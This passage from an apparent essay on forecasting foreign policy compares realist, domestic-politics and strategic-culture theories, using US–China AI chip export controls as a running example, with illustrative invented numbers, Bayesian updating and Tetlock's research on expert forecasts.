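Coalition size also does not show which supporters a leader listens to. Economists expect a country to gain overall from freer trade, but Jervis notes that less competitive industries lose by it, and the resulting conflict influences both trade and security policy. A large stake in a policy does not guarantee influence over it, though. Jervis mentions that the trading and financial sectors had only limited political power before the First World War.

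Companies are usually better organized than the public. Suppose a chip sale earns one firm $5 billion and does $6 billion of damage to the security of 340 million Americans. The country loses overall, but each person's share of the damage is about $18, too little for most people to write to Congress about, while the firm will hire lobbyists. This favors looser export controls, but companies disagree about them. Nvidia wants to sell to China, while Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI developers, has supported restrictions.

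American export controls protect Chinese chipmakers much as a tariff would, because they keep Nvidia's best products away from Huawei's customers. Huawei has reason to want Beijing to block those products even if Washington allows their sale, while Chinese AI developers have reason to want them let in. Given these competing interests, China may not accept every chip the United States is willing to sell. Chinese firms also have to lobby more carefully than American ones. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial company, days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticized them in public.

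### A forecast from five actors

Bueno de Mesquita also developed a forecasting model that combines pressures of this kind. For each actor, an analyst estimates influence (how much the actor could affect the outcome), salience (how high a priority the issue is) and position (the outcome the actor supports). In its simplest form, the model takes an average of the positions, giving more weight to actors with more influence and salience:

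forecast = sum of (influence × salience × position) / sum of (influence × salience)

The example below uses the same scale of chip-export openness, where 50 now means licensed sales of chips about a generation behind the best. All the numbers are invented.

| Actor | Influence | Salience | Position | Influence × salience | Influence × salience × position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| President | 100 | 0.6 | 50 | 60 | 3,000 |
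| Commerce's export-control officials | 50 | 0.8 | 25 | 40 | 1,000 |
| Treasury | 60 | 0.5 | 60 | 30 | 1,800 |
| China hawks in Congress | 75 | 0.4 | 10 | 30 | 300 |
| Nvidia | 40 | 1.0 | 90 | 40 | 3,600 |
| Total | | | | 200 | 9,700 |

The forecast is 9,700 / 200, or 48.5. Suppose reporters find licensed American chips in a Chinese military laboratory, and the salience of the issue for the hawks in Congress doubles to 0.8. The forecast falls to 10,000 / 230, or about 43.5, although nobody has changed position or gained influence. If the president's salience had risen to 1.0 instead, the forecast would have moved only to 48.75, because the president was already close to the average. The actors to watch are those far from the current forecast whose interest in the issue is growing.

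A forecast given as a point on a scale must be converted into a probability before it can receive a Brier score. If the model's past errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points (also an invented assumption), the chance that policy ends up above 60 is about 13% before the laboratory discovery and 5% after it.

Fuller versions of the model treat the issue as a game in which actors can change position over several rounds of bargaining. The 2009 version added a measure of flexibility, meaning how much an actor values reaching agreement over holding out and perhaps losing. Analysts usually get their estimates from country specialists, and Bueno de Mesquita maintains that the model forecasts better than those specialists do.

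The formula also helps in assessing Xi's power. If a leader has an influence of 100 and four other actors have 25 each, all with a salience of 1, the leader has half the total weight. If the others have only 5 each, the leader's share rises to 83%, and the forecast is close to whatever the leader wants. But if the leader's salience then drops to 0.1 because other matters take priority, the share falls to a third, so ministries and provinces can still decide much of what Xi does not have time for.

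### Do presidents simply override their agencies?

Kennedy made the final choice in 1962 himself. Krasner argued in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* that a president "chooses most of the important players and sets the rules". Bendor and Hammond ask why a president who can also dismiss those players would need to bargain with them. They find little horse-trading in Allison's own account of the ExCom and note that the blockade was the option Kennedy and his closest associates came to favor.

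Officials do not reliably speak for their departments either. McNamara ran the Defense Department but argued for restraint while many of the officers under him wanted to attack. The maxim that where you stand depends on where you sit is even less help in predicting a commerce secretary's position, because the department has to both promote and control American exports.

Bendor and Hammond also distinguish disagreements about goals from disagreements about how to reach them. Most Americans in the chip debate say they want the United States to stay ahead of China. If they mean it, they are arguing about whether chip sales hold back Chinese chipmakers more than the sales help Chinese AI developers. New evidence could then change the policy without any bargaining.

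These are good objections to Model III, but weaker ones to the idea that agencies matter. Kennedy had the authority to decide but lacked accurate information, and he gave up the air strike partly because of an incorrect Air Force estimate. Agencies may also have allies in Congress who can make trouble for a president. Bendor and Hammond cite a 1975 study by Kohl, who found that bureaucratic politics flourished mainly when the president and top aides paid little attention to an issue or had no clear view of it. A forecaster can check for both conditions in advance, at least in Washington.

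The five-actor example suggests testing the two views on decisions in which the president's position is far from that of most of the government. With the president at 50, the model gives 48.5 and a simple override gives 50, so no likely outcome would distinguish the two. With the president at 80, the model gives 57.5 and an override gives 80.

### Can enough actors explain any outcome?

Bendor and Hammond call Allison's Model III "an analytical kitchen sink". It includes officials' posts, personalities, friendships, past commitments and misunderstandings, but Allison did not specify how much each one counts. He and Philip Zelikow published a revised edition in 1999. Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, judged that it still did not explain the crisis and left some of the first edition's conceptual problems unresolved.

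Even when the theory is written as a formula, an analyst can adjust the inputs afterward to fit the outcome. Suppose the government in the example settles on a policy of 60 when the forecast was 48.5. The analyst could decide that the president had really been at 75, and that Congress had been distracted and its salience was only 0.2. The formula then gives 59.7. The analyst could easily defend both changes with a few newspaper quotations. Such changes are even easier to defend for Chinese decisions, because outsiders seldom know what position a ministry took.

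As with any theory, the remedy is to write down the actors and their numbers before the decision. Bendor and Hammond also recommend using fewer variables, perhaps only the domestic political environment and the relations between superiors and subordinates. A forecast based only on the president's position is a natural baseline, and the larger model should beat it over a series of decisions before anyone relies on the other four actors.

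## National character and strategic culture: inherited beliefs decide

Bueno de Mesquita's forecasting model starts from what each official or firm wants, without explaining why they want it. An official who grew up believing that foreigners exploit weakness will interpret an offer of talks differently from one who learned that trade makes rivals less hostile. Scholars of strategic culture think such inherited beliefs explain much of what states do. Their field grew out of wartime attempts to describe the character of whole peoples.

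### From character to culture

In 1944 the US Office of War Information asked the anthropologist Ruth Benedict to work out how the Japanese thought and what they would do. She could not visit Japan, so she interviewed Japanese immigrants in the United States and studied novels and films. In *The Chrysanthemum and the Sword* (1946) she described the Japanese as bound by exact obligations, above all to the emperor. She wrote that they could abandon conquest once it had failed because they judged conduct by the situation more than by fixed principles. Her account fitted the calm of the American occupation, but the book came out a year after the surrender.

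Nathan Leites of RAND, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force, searched the writings of Lenin and Stalin for the rules Soviet leaders followed. These included pressing every advantage and retreating without shame before superior strength. Leites later added a psychoanalytic account of the Bolshevik temperament. The diplomat George Kennan attributed Soviet conduct to communist ideology and an older Russian insecurity. In 1947 he predicted that firm resistance would eventually bring "either the break-up or the gradual mellowing of Soviet power". The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, but Kennan's prediction is hard to score because he gave no deadline or probability.

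Most political scientists had given up on national character by the 1960s. Some of the work was embarrassing, such as Geoffrey Gorer's attempt to link Russian politics to the tight swaddling of Russian babies. Alex Inkeles and Daniel Levinson pointed out in 1954 that hardly anyone had tested the personalities of representative samples, and that a modern nation might contain several common types. Many arguments were also circular, since analysts inferred an aggressive character from aggressive policies and then used that character to explain the policies. In 2005, Antonio Terracciano and colleagues compared 49 cultures and found almost no relation between a nation's supposed character and its members' measured personalities.

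Strategic culture avoids some of these problems. It concerns beliefs that officers and officials learn, so a researcher can look for them in training manuals and memoranda without knowing anyone's personality. The term comes from *The Soviet Strategic Culture* (Snyder 1977), another RAND study. American planners were then considering limited nuclear war, in which each side would strike a few targets and spare the rest. Jack Snyder argued that this conflicted with deeply rooted Soviet beliefs, so Moscow might not show the restraint the plans relied on. He added that the evidence on Soviet doctrine was ambiguous, that such beliefs could change slowly, and that the pressures of a crisis might outweigh them. No such war took place, so his forecast was never tested. By 1990 Snyder had become wary of the whole concept, and he subtitled an essay on it "Caveat Emptor".

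### The best case for culture

Structural realists expect states in similar positions to behave similarly. The two Cold War superpowers both had enormous nuclear arsenals and a single main rival, yet they thought about war differently. Gray (1999), in *Strategic culture as context*, recalls that American experts searched in vain for a Soviet equivalent of their own idea of strategic stability. American naval planners looked for a Soviet maritime strategy to match theirs, but Soviet commanders regarded the navy mostly as support for war on land.

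A realist could reply that Russia has long land borders and poor access to the sea, so its position was never really the same as America's. Better evidence for culture would be a habit that survived a change in circumstances. Colin Gray's example is Britain, which raised a mass army for the First World War and then returned to thinking of itself as a sea power. But outside pressure outweighed that habit when the stakes were highest, and Gray concedes that culture does not explain why Britain fought as a land power in the first place.

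Germany and Japan after the Cold War are a stronger case for strategic culture. Waltz wrote in 1993 that both would probably come to want nuclear weapons as their power grew. More than thirty years later neither has built any, and for most of that time both spent modestly on defense for such rich countries. American protection could also explain this restraint. To tell whether culture or protection was responsible, we would have to see what each country did after losing that protection.

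Culture may also affect what a government regards as a threat. In *The Culture of National Security*, Katzenstein (1996) accepts that states seek material power but argues that the people who define states' security interests respond to cultural factors. American officials worry far more about North Korea's few dozen warheads than about Britain's much larger arsenal, which a count of weapons alone would not predict.

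### Johnston's study of Ming China

China used to look like a clear example of culture restraining a state's use of power. Confucian scholars condemned aggressive war, and the Ming dynasty (1368–1644) built most of the Great Wall that survives today. Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist now at Harvard, tested this view in *Cultural Realism* (1995).

He first asked whether China had a coherent strategic culture. In his account, which he repeated in the 2023 talk *Caveat Emptor*, a strategic culture contains answers to three questions: how common conflict is in human affairs, how far one side's gain is the other's loss, and how well violence works. People who think conflict is constant, zero-sum and best settled by force should prefer attack to defense, and defense to accommodation through trade or concessions. People with the opposite beliefs should reverse the order. If a tradition's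 main texts disagree about the order, the tradition has no single strategic culture.

The texts were the Seven Military Classics, which include Sun Zi's *Art of War* and formed the basis of China's military examinations from 1083. Johnston charted the causal claims in each text, a method called cognitive mapping, to see which actions the writer expected to bring security. He also studied the texts' symbolic language to see what kinds of action it justified. Three strategies can be ranked in six ways, so seven unrelated books would rarely agree on a ranking by chance. But these books were not fully independent, because officials had selected them for a single syllabus.

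Johnston then read memorials, the written advice that Ming officials sent to the emperor, about how to deal with the Mongols on the northern frontier. He found that the officials' preferences broadly matched those in the classics. Both used Confucian language about virtue and winning without fighting, but he concluded that this language served mainly to make decisions look legitimate and that much harsher beliefs guided strategy. He called these beliefs the parabellum view, after the Latin saying "if you want peace, prepare for war". Officials who held it preferred to attack, ideally first, but waited or made concessions when China was too weak.

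A structural realist would expect the same of any state, but Johnston argues that officials had learned to see the world this way and could have learned otherwise. The court's dealings with the Mongol leader Altan Khan support him. Altan Khan asked for trade for years, the court mostly refused, and in 1550 his raiders reached the outskirts of Beijing. After the court granted him regular markets in 1571, large raids on that part of the frontier largely stopped. A workable deal had been available, and the belief that dealings with the Mongols were zero-sum probably helped delay it, though quarrels at court did too.

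In a review of *Cultural Realism*, the historian Joseph Esherick admired the book's rigor but objected to how Johnston classified the evidence. Johnston counted advice to attack Mongols who were already raiding inside Ming territory as a preference for offensive force, although most people would call that defense. He also treated advice to hold back as a response to military weakness. Esherick asked whether Chinese political preferences had kept the army weak, in which case culture would explain the restraint. The book's conclusion cites research that Communist China used violence in 72% of its foreign policy crises, against 27% for the Soviet Union and 18% for the United States. These figures alone are weak evidence about culture, because many of China's crises took place on its own borders.

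Scholars still disagree about what the tradition teaches. Ford (2016), in *Realpolitik with Chinese Characteristics*, largely sides with Johnston and finds that calculations of cost and opportunity matter more than the peaceful values Beijing advertises. Stevens (2026), in *Sunzi, the Military Classics, and the Chinese way of war by punishment*, also rejects the idea of a uniquely peaceful China, but describes a culture that is defensive in strategy and offensive in tactics. If Stevens is right, a forecaster would be wrong to treat a sudden Chinese strike as the start of a wider expansion, because its aim could be limited and defensive.

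### Can culture be separated from behavior?

Johnston's method works only if an analyst can identify beliefs without looking at the behavior they are supposed to explain. He accused Gray and other early writers of defining "culture" to include everything from geography to past behavior, which made their claims impossible to disprove.

Gray replied that culture cannot be separated from behavior, because it is present in everything strategists do. "Germans cannot help but be Germans," he wrote, whether they are fighting the war they want or one forced on them. He compared Johnston to a doctor who treats body and mind as entirely separate. On this view, culture gives behavior its meaning but does not reliably cause it, and scholars should use it to interpret what a state has done more than to predict what it will do.

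Gray and Johnston agreed on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. In *Strategic cultures revisited* (1999), Johnston noted that both thought strategic cultures were independent of the distribution of power and helped explain how groups use force. In *What is the context* (2003), Stuart Poore found problems with both positions. Gray claimed that all strategic behavior is cultural but still treated geography as a separate influence. Johnston wanted to measure cultures but had trouble explaining how new ones arise and take over. Poore preferred Gray's approach and recommended describing individual cases in detail over testing cause and effect.

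Forecasters can test little of that approach, whatever its merits for historians, because blocking a chip sale and approving one would both count as typically American. Gray does make one testable claim, that officials fall back on "cultural instinct" when they have to act quickly. If he is right, a government's hurried decisions should follow its traditions more closely than its slow ones do. Researchers could check this by comparing decisions made in the first hours of past crises with those made in long negotiations.

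### What people say about China and AI

The most common cultural claim about China concerns the "century of humiliation", the period from the First Opium War (1839–1842) to the Communist victory in 1949, when foreign powers repeatedly defeated China and imposed unequal treaties. On this view, Chinese leaders see chip controls as a new attempt to keep their country weak, and will accept serious losses to avoid being seen to give in. Every great power dislikes threats, so defiance alone is weak evidence for the claim. A better test is to compare Beijing's responses to public and private demands that would harm China about equally. If it gives in to the public ones just as often, the memory of humiliation has less influence than people think. The Communist Party also expanded patriotic education about this history after the 1989 Tiananmen protests, which suggests that leaders can use the memory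 to justify what they already want.

Self-reliance has been a party slogan since Mao's wartime years in Yan'an, and Xi Jinping now applies it to chips and AI. If China's preference for self-reliance is cultural, it should want its own chips even when better foreign ones are cheap and the supply is safe. If the preference is a response to American controls, it should weaken when the supply looks secure. Before those controls, China imported enormous numbers of chips while subsidizing its own industry, so the record partly supports both explanations. If Beijing decided to rely on American chips for a decade under a guarantee it trusted, that would be strong evidence against the cultural explanation. The United States has no Maoist tradition, but its Congress also approved about $39 billion in subsidies for domestic chipmaking in 2022.

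Another claim is that China is unusually patient. Johnston lists long-term thinking among the common American stereotypes of China, along with Henry Kissinger's use of the board game Go to explain Chinese strategy. According to Chas Freeman, an American diplomat who was there, Premier Zhou Enlai was talking about the French student protests of 1968 when he said in 1972 that it was "too early to say" what they had achieved, but the remark is often cited as evidence of patience because people think he meant the French Revolution. Mao's Great Leap Forward is evidence against the claim, since it set out to overtake British steel production within years and led to a famine that killed tens of millions. For AI, the claim would be weaker if Beijing repeatedly gave up long-term leverage, such as its control of rare earths, for quick relief from chip restrictions.

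### What people say about the United States and AI

Gray thought that Americans are "machine-minded" about war and at their worst seek a technological peace where they need a political one. Some advice on AI fits this description. *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that China is unlikely to cooperate on AI's dangers and that the United States should therefore pursue "decisive technical superiority". But the same study quotes Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world", so the belief in technological superiority is not only American. Gray's claim makes a distinctive prediction when Washington has to choose between keeping a clear lead and accepting limits that it can verify. Accepting the limits would count against the claim. The 1972 treaty that restricted missile defenses is a partial precedent, although the United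 States left it in 2002.

The other American theme is mission. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Drexel (2026) quotes former senator Kyrsten Sinema's call to "make sure that American values are the values of the world". If this sense of mission drives policy, Washington should favor democracies over friendly autocracies when allocating the best chips. In May 2025 the Trump administration instead backed large AI projects in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both monarchies. If the mission is redefined as spreading American technology, on the theory that democracy will follow, then almost any sale fits. Drexel doubts that technology carries its makers' values. He points out that American engineers built the internet on libertarian principles, and that China turned it into a tool of censorship with help from American companies.

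Such talk may matter even when it does not reveal a deep tradition. *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, argues that calling the competition an arms race helps make it one, because the label shapes budgets and military plans. To show this, a researcher would need cases in which the language changed before the spending did.

### The charge of stereotyping

Intelligence analysts warn against mirror imaging, the assumption that a rival thinks as they do. Johnston warns against "maximum difference imaging", the opposite assumption that a rival thinks very differently, and considers the United States and China especially prone to it. Mahnken, for example, reports in *Secrecy and Stratagem* that Chinese strategists contrast a warlike, expansionist West with their own supposedly pacifist tradition.

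Gray responds that some stereotyping is unavoidable and that stereotypes can be accurate. In the Second World War, many American soldiers expected the German army to be rigid, while British soldiers expected it to be flexible, and the British were right. But this example supports him less than it seems to, because the British had recently fought that army and knew how it operated, which is different from knowing what Germans are like.

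Johnston proposes that analysts stop attaching national names to strategic cultures. They would instead say that the people now making decisions in Beijing hold certain beliefs, which other people in China may reject and people elsewhere may share. He finds at least three sets of beliefs in China. In the first, conflict is constant and zero-sum. The second is ordinary power politics with room for shared interests. In the third, trade and international institutions keep disputes under control. This proposal answers much of the charge, but it requires forecasters to find out which group Xi listens to, which is a question about domestic politics.

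### Germany and Japan after 1945

Germany and Japan provide good evidence for lasting habits, but they are also a serious problem for the theory. In 1940 both were conquering their neighbors. By the mid-1950s Japan had a constitution renouncing war, and many West Germans opposed having an army at all. Gray wrote that if a culture can be reshaped from one decade to the next, it probably should not be called a culture.

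One reply is that total defeat and foreign occupation are rare enough to count as exceptions, and that culture is stable between such shocks. Another, which follows from Johnston's point about rival cultures within a country, is that defeat discredited the militarists and brought back people who already held different beliefs. Shidehara Kijuro, Japan's second prime minister after the surrender, had been known for conciliatory diplomacy as foreign minister in the 1920s. Structural realists argue more simply that both countries were occupied and then protected by the United States, so they had little freedom and less need to rearm.

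Events since 2022 somewhat favor the realists. Three days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Germany announced a special fund of 100 billion euros for its armed forces, and in December 2022 Japan decided to raise its security spending to 2% of GDP. Both governments changed course without a defeat or an occupation, though neither has sought its own nuclear weapons.

An analyst who predicted from Germany's strategic culture that it would remain reluctant to use force would have been right in nearly every year from 1960 to 2021, but so would one who assumed that nothing would change. To improve on that assumption, the analyst has to predict how a government will respond to something new, such as a rival's sudden lead in AI, and explain why another government in the same position would respond differently.

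## Where the theories give different forecasts

Even an accurate forecast cannot help anyone choose among the three families of theory if all three imply it. The table below shows what each family implies for six decisions about AI. Few theorists have written about chips or minerals, so most entries are inferences from theorists' work on other subjects.

The realist entries rest mainly on Waltz. In a 2018 exchange of letters with Rosato and colleagues about how far realists can draw on domestic politics, Davide Fiammenghi lists hypotheses from Waltz's work that other scholars had overlooked. One is that all but small and poorly endowed states try to depend less on others economically. Another is that nuclear weapons make war between the states that have them rarer and less intense.

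| Decision | Structural realism | Domestic politics | Strategic culture | Do all three agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tightening controls while ahead | Yes, on whatever the rival can't get elsewhere | Yes, when hawks and control officials outweigh the sellers | Yes, because Americans trust in technological superiority | Yes |
| Selling advanced chips for revenue | No, unless the rival can get something nearly as good | Yes, if the seller wins over the president | No, because a sale gives up part of the lead | No |
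| Refusing chips that a rival offers | Not until its own chips are nearly as good | Only if its chipmakers have more influence than its AI developers | Yes, early and at a real cost, for the sake of self-reliance | No |
| Cutting a rival off from minerals | Yes, for as long as the rival has no other source | Yes, until the lost trade hurts people the leader needs | Yes, and for longer if the rival has made public threats | On starting, but not on stopping |
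| Signing limits on AI | Only limits that each side can check or that cost it little | Yes, if the leader gains at home and nobody can block the deal | Not if Washington would give up a clear lead | No |
| Striking or seizing compute | Very unlikely between nuclear powers | Very unlikely, because a lost war could cost the leader office | Very unlikely while the other side is strong | Yes |

The rows on tightening controls and on striking or seizing compute can't be used to test the theories as they stand. The row on controls would be more useful if it were narrowed to cases where China is catching up during a trade truce. Structural realists expect Washington to tighten controls anyway, while domestic-politics theorists expect officials to hold back to preserve the truce.

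Forecasts of an attack are harder to test. Waltz also thought that dependent states sometimes project power to control the resources they need. This could suggest that a state would seize chip plants, though his view of nuclear weapons suggests otherwise. *Understanding change in times of crises* (He, Wivel and colleagues, 2026) likewise expects nuclear deterrence to make a major war between the United States and China unlikely, but does not rule out a limited one over Taiwan. The theories differ over what might cause an attack, but attacks are too rare for anyone to judge soon which theory is right.

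Behind the other rows are three cruxes, questions whose answers would change which theory a forecaster should use.

### Does policy follow power or the coalition in office?

Structural realists expect chip policy to change when the power gap between the United States and China changes. Domestic-politics theorists expect it to change when different people have influence over the president. But both theories can explain the same record. President Biden, for example, kept much of Trump's China policy, including the trade war. A realist would point to China's growing strength. *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed* (Mattes 2023) attributes the continuity on trade partly to Biden and Trump competing for the same blue-collar voters.

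A better test would be a case where one cause changes and the other doesn't, such as a Chinese breakthrough in chipmaking under a president whose supporters and advisers remain the same. If U.S. policy doesn't change in response, that is evidence against structural realism.

Realists do have a strong record on arms. In the letters by Fiammenghi and colleagues, Sebastian Rosato and Joseph Parent report that great powers reacted promptly, through arming or imitation, about 80% of the time between 1816 and 1990. They conclude that domestic politics adds little to explaining balancing. Kevin Narizny, whose article *On Systemic Paradigms and Domestic Politics* (2017) started the exchange, replied that this leaves open how states come to define their interests.

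The 80% figure is also weaker evidence for choosing between the theories than it seems, because voters and arms manufacturers too want more weapons when a rival is building them. If domestic-politics theorists would have expected a prompt reaction 70% of the time, each such reaction favors realism by a ratio of only 8 to 7. The figure also concerns building weapons, which is a different decision from refusing to sell chips.

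### Do two states in the same position act alike?

Rose (1998), in *Neoclassical Realism and Theories of Foreign Policy*, noted that states with very different governments often act alike in similar situations, which domestic-politics theories have trouble explaining. He also noted that structural realism has trouble explaining why states in similar positions sometimes act differently.

The two sides can disagree even about a single case. In the 2018 letters, Jeffrey Taliaferro, Steven Lobell and Norrin Ripsman point out that Australia, France, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia all joined the American "war on terror" after the attacks of September 11, 2001, despite their different governments. Narizny answers that Washington only had to persuade Australia, while it gave Pakistan enormous amounts of aid. The four countries made the same choice, but what it took to get them to agree varied widely,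 and a forecaster who knew only their positions would have misjudged it.

The United States and China offer a similar comparison because the United States controls advanced chips that China needs, and China controls rare earths that the United States needs. If both governments cut off supplies under similar threats and restore them for similar concessions, that supports structural realism. If Beijing holds out longer than Washington after a public demand, that supports the cultural account. The comparison is imperfect because China is behind in chips and the United States is trying to stay ahead.

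### Does a new leader change policy?

If the balance of power drives policy, replacing a leader should matter little. In *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, Leeds and Mattes (2022) tested this on alliances, UN General Assembly votes, economic sanctions and trade, using data from 1919 to 2018 for countries with more than 500,000 people. They found that policy was more likely to change when a new leader relied on different groups for support than the previous leader. Democracies were at least as steady as other states, and often steadier, on alliances, UN votes and sanctions, but they also changed course on trade.

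Mattes gives two reasons for the steadiness. Successive leaders who each need about half the voters share many supporters, and legislatures, courts and officials can slow a leader who wants change. The United States was so consistent about sanctions that the researchers found a link between new coalitions and sanctions policy only when they left the country out.

Chip controls are meant to weaken a rival, as sanctions are, but they also create winners and losers among American companies, as trade policy does. A new president is likely to leave them mostly unchanged if they follow the pattern of American sanctions, but a president with different supporters is likely to change them if they follow the pattern of trade policy. In September 2023 Mattes expected "quite a bit of continuity on China" whoever won the 2024 election, because the international situation would constrain any president.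 Mattes did not say how much change would prove this forecast wrong, so it can't be scored.

A change of leader also cannot explain a reversal within one presidency. China's decisions cannot show whether a change of leader matters, because Xi has led the country since 2012.

How much a leader matters may also depend on the kind of decision. According to an article in Good Authority, a political science publication, leaders make little difference to routine decisions or to emergencies with one obvious response, and more to the many situations in between. Renewing an ordinary license is routine, while deciding whether to allow a new class of chip leaves a president several reasonable options. In a sudden compute crisis, the president's personality might matter less than people expect.

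### Neoclassical realism

Neoclassical realists try to combine these theories by putting the causes in order. Rose named the school in a review of several books on how great powers respond to gaining or losing strength. He puts relative power first, as the long-run limit on a state's foreign policy, and domestic conditions second.

One such condition is what leaders believe about the balance of power. Rose draws on Aaron Friedberg's study of Britain around 1900, which found that officials responded haphazardly to Britain's relative decline and ignored or hid some serious weaknesses. Another is how much of the country's wealth the government can use. Fareed Zakaria argued that the United States became very active abroad only long after it grew rich, because its federal government had been too weak to use that wealth.

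The second condition matters for AI because private companies own most American compute. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the United States has 70% of the world's AI compute and its government can direct a tenth of that, while China has 15% and its government can direct half. The two governments then control 7% and 7.5% of the world total. A structural realist could see a large American lead where a neoclassical realist sees near equality.

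Rose also gives culture a role. Americans have long agreed that other countries should adopt their institutions, but have disagreed about whether to set an example or spread them actively. The active approach had prevailed by Woodrow Wilson's time. Rose would explain that change first by the great increase in American power, and then use American ideas to explain the particular policies that followed.

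Later writers have made the theory more ambitious. According to a review from the London School of Economics, Ripsman, Taliaferro and Lobell's 2016 book divides the earlier literature into "Type I" work, which explains cases that structural realists get wrong, and "Type II" work, which explains foreign policy more generally. They wanted a "Type III", a theory of international politics as a whole. According to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, they believe it can predict everything from behavior in short crises to long-term changes in the international system.

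Linde Desmaele (in Meibauer, Desmaele and colleagues, 2020, *Forum*) adds that states copy what works for their rivals but build it onto their existing institutions. On this view, China might copy the American rush to build data centers while leaving much of the work to its provinces.

### Does neoclassical realism predict anything?

Neoclassical realism makes one clear long-term prediction, that a state's ambitions abroad will eventually grow or shrink with its relative power. China's conduct since 1998 fits this well. But offensive realists would have predicted the same conduct, so it is little evidence for neoclassical realism in particular.

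Over a year or two, neoclassical realism as usually stated mostly classifies the causes of decisions after they are made, because an analyst can attribute any surprise to domestic politics or a president's misjudgment. Rose acknowledged that critics might see the emphasis on perceptions as "a giant fudge factor", and that being hard to disprove is a serious weakness. The problem has grown since then, because Meibauer and colleagues now list public opinion, media pressure, regime type and culture among the domestic factors.

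Taliaferro, Lobell and Ripsman offer a rule for when domestic politics should matter. Leaders can pursue other goals when their state is fairly safe, but they put security first when it is in danger. The exception is that leaders facing an "immediate threat of losing power" may put their own survival ahead of security if they think the damage will be bearable. Narizny asks whether "immediate" means two weeks, two months or two years, and objects that nobody can test a rule that depends on what leaders privately believe. Narizny thinks scholars should abandon neoclassical realism altogether. Structural realists are in a poor position to agree, since Waltz called his own theory's predictions "indeterminate" (*Henry Farrell Should Know Better*, The National Interest).

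The part of the rule about safety can produce forecasts of its own, so abandoning the rule would be a mistake. The next table gives invented probabilities that Washington will approve the sale of a near-leading chip to China in a given year.

| American lead | Coalition in office | Structural realism | Domestic politics | Neoclassical realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | Favors sales | 40% | 60% | 60% |
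| Wide | Opposes sales | 40% | 15% | 15% |
| Narrow | Favors sales | 10% | 60% | 15% |
| Narrow | Opposes sales | 10% | 15% | 10% |

The two theories give different forecasts when the lead is narrow (for example, less than a year between the two countries' best models) and the governing coalition favors sales. Neoclassical realists expect Washington to block the chip, while domestic-politics theorists expect it to approve the sale. Approval would therefore count as evidence for the domestic-politics theorists.

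### Weighing the theories with Bayes' rule

One event seldom proves a theory right or wrong, but it can shift how much weight each deserves. Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift:

new weight = (old weight × chance of the event under that theory) / (sum of the same product for every theory)

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, explain how to apply Bayes' rule to a single historical case. They advise comparing a theory with specific rivals, because how likely an event is if the theory is false depends on which alternative is true. The hypotheses should also be mutually exclusive. Power, domestic politics and culture can all affect the same decision, so each hypothesis here is that one of them mostly accounts for chip policy. If there is no good reason to favor one hypothesis, all of them can start with equal weights.

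Suppose Washington licenses a chip for China within a year of banning it. The chances in the table are again only illustrative.

| What mostly drives policy | Starting weight | Chance of a reversal | Weight after a reversal | Weight after a year without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of power | 1/3 | 15% | 23% | 36% |
| Domestic politics | 1/3 | 40% | 62% | 26% |
| Strategic culture | 1/3 | 10% | 15% | 38% |

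The equal starting weights cancel out, so the new weight for domestic politics is 0.40 / (0.15 + 0.40 + 0.10), or 62%. A year without a reversal lowers that weight, though by less, so anyone who counts only the reversals will overweight domestic politics. The 40% is based on a theory of bargaining among officials and firms. A theorist who expects policy to change only with the coalition in office would give a much lower figure, since the coalition has hardly changed within the year.

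A realist might object that Huawei had nearly matched the banned chip, which would make selling it sensible, and put the chance of a reversal at 35%. With the other figures unchanged, the weights become 41% for the balance of power, 47% for domestic politics and 12% for culture. Domestic politics loses most of its apparent lead, and the disagreement is now about how good Huawei's chip was, which engineers can investigate. Fairfield and Charman consider locating the disagreement in this way an important use of the method, since they accept that the numbers are partly arbitrary.

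The result also depends on which theories are compared. If neoclassical realism is added to the original three, with a forecast of a 30% chance of a reversal, and all four start with equal weight, the weight on domestic politics after the same reversal is 42% instead of 62%.

### Why ten reversals are not ten tests

Suppose the same administration reverses itself ten times. If each reversal were a separate test, the odds in favor of domestic politics over the balance of power would be (0.40 / 0.15)^10, or about 18,000 to 1. Domestic politics would have more than 99.99% of the weight.

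But ten reversals by one administration probably share their causes. The same president hears from the same advisers and chip companies, and a single trade deal may require several rule changes. After the first reversal, even a convinced structural realist would expect more, because it showed that this president does not see chip sales as much of a threat.

Fairfield and Charman therefore stress that the chance of each new piece of evidence must be estimated in light of the evidence already used. Suppose that, after the first reversal, the chance of each further one is 75% if domestic politics mostly drives policy and 70% under either of the other hypotheses. The nine later reversals then multiply the odds in favor of domestic politics by (0.75 / 0.70)^9, or about 1.9, which raises that hypothesis's weight from 62% to only 75%.

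Two reversals by administrations with different presidents, advisers and supporters would raise it to 83%, if the second did not simply follow from the first.

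## How the schools and their experts have done as forecasters

Few scholars of international politics attach probabilities and deadlines to their claims. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has spent decades asking experts for both and comparing their forecasts with the outcomes, but he mostly grouped the experts by training and style of thought, not by theory. The evidence about the theories comes largely from a few published predictions by well-known scholars.

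### Tetlock's study of 284 experts

Between 1984 and 2003, Tetlock collected 82,361 predictions from 284 experts, and he published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Collins describes the design in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, holding or gaining ground at the next election, and the expert divided ten points among them. Tetlock then checked whether events given a 30% chance happened about 30% of the time (calibration), and whether the expert gave higher probabilities to events that happened than to those that did not (discrimination).

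The experts did only slightly better than they would have by giving each of the three possible outcomes a one-third chance, though far better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates. Collins reports that they did worse than simple rules that projected the recent past forward, and that statistical models beat them by more. They were no more accurate inside their own specialty than outside it. According to a review of Tetlock's later book *Superforecasting*, about 15% of the events that they gave little or no chance happened. The economist Bryan Caplan objected that the three-answer format made equal-odds guessing look better, since it left out absurd outcomes that any expert would have rejected. That objection doesn't explain why the experts did worse than the simple rules, which answered the same questions.

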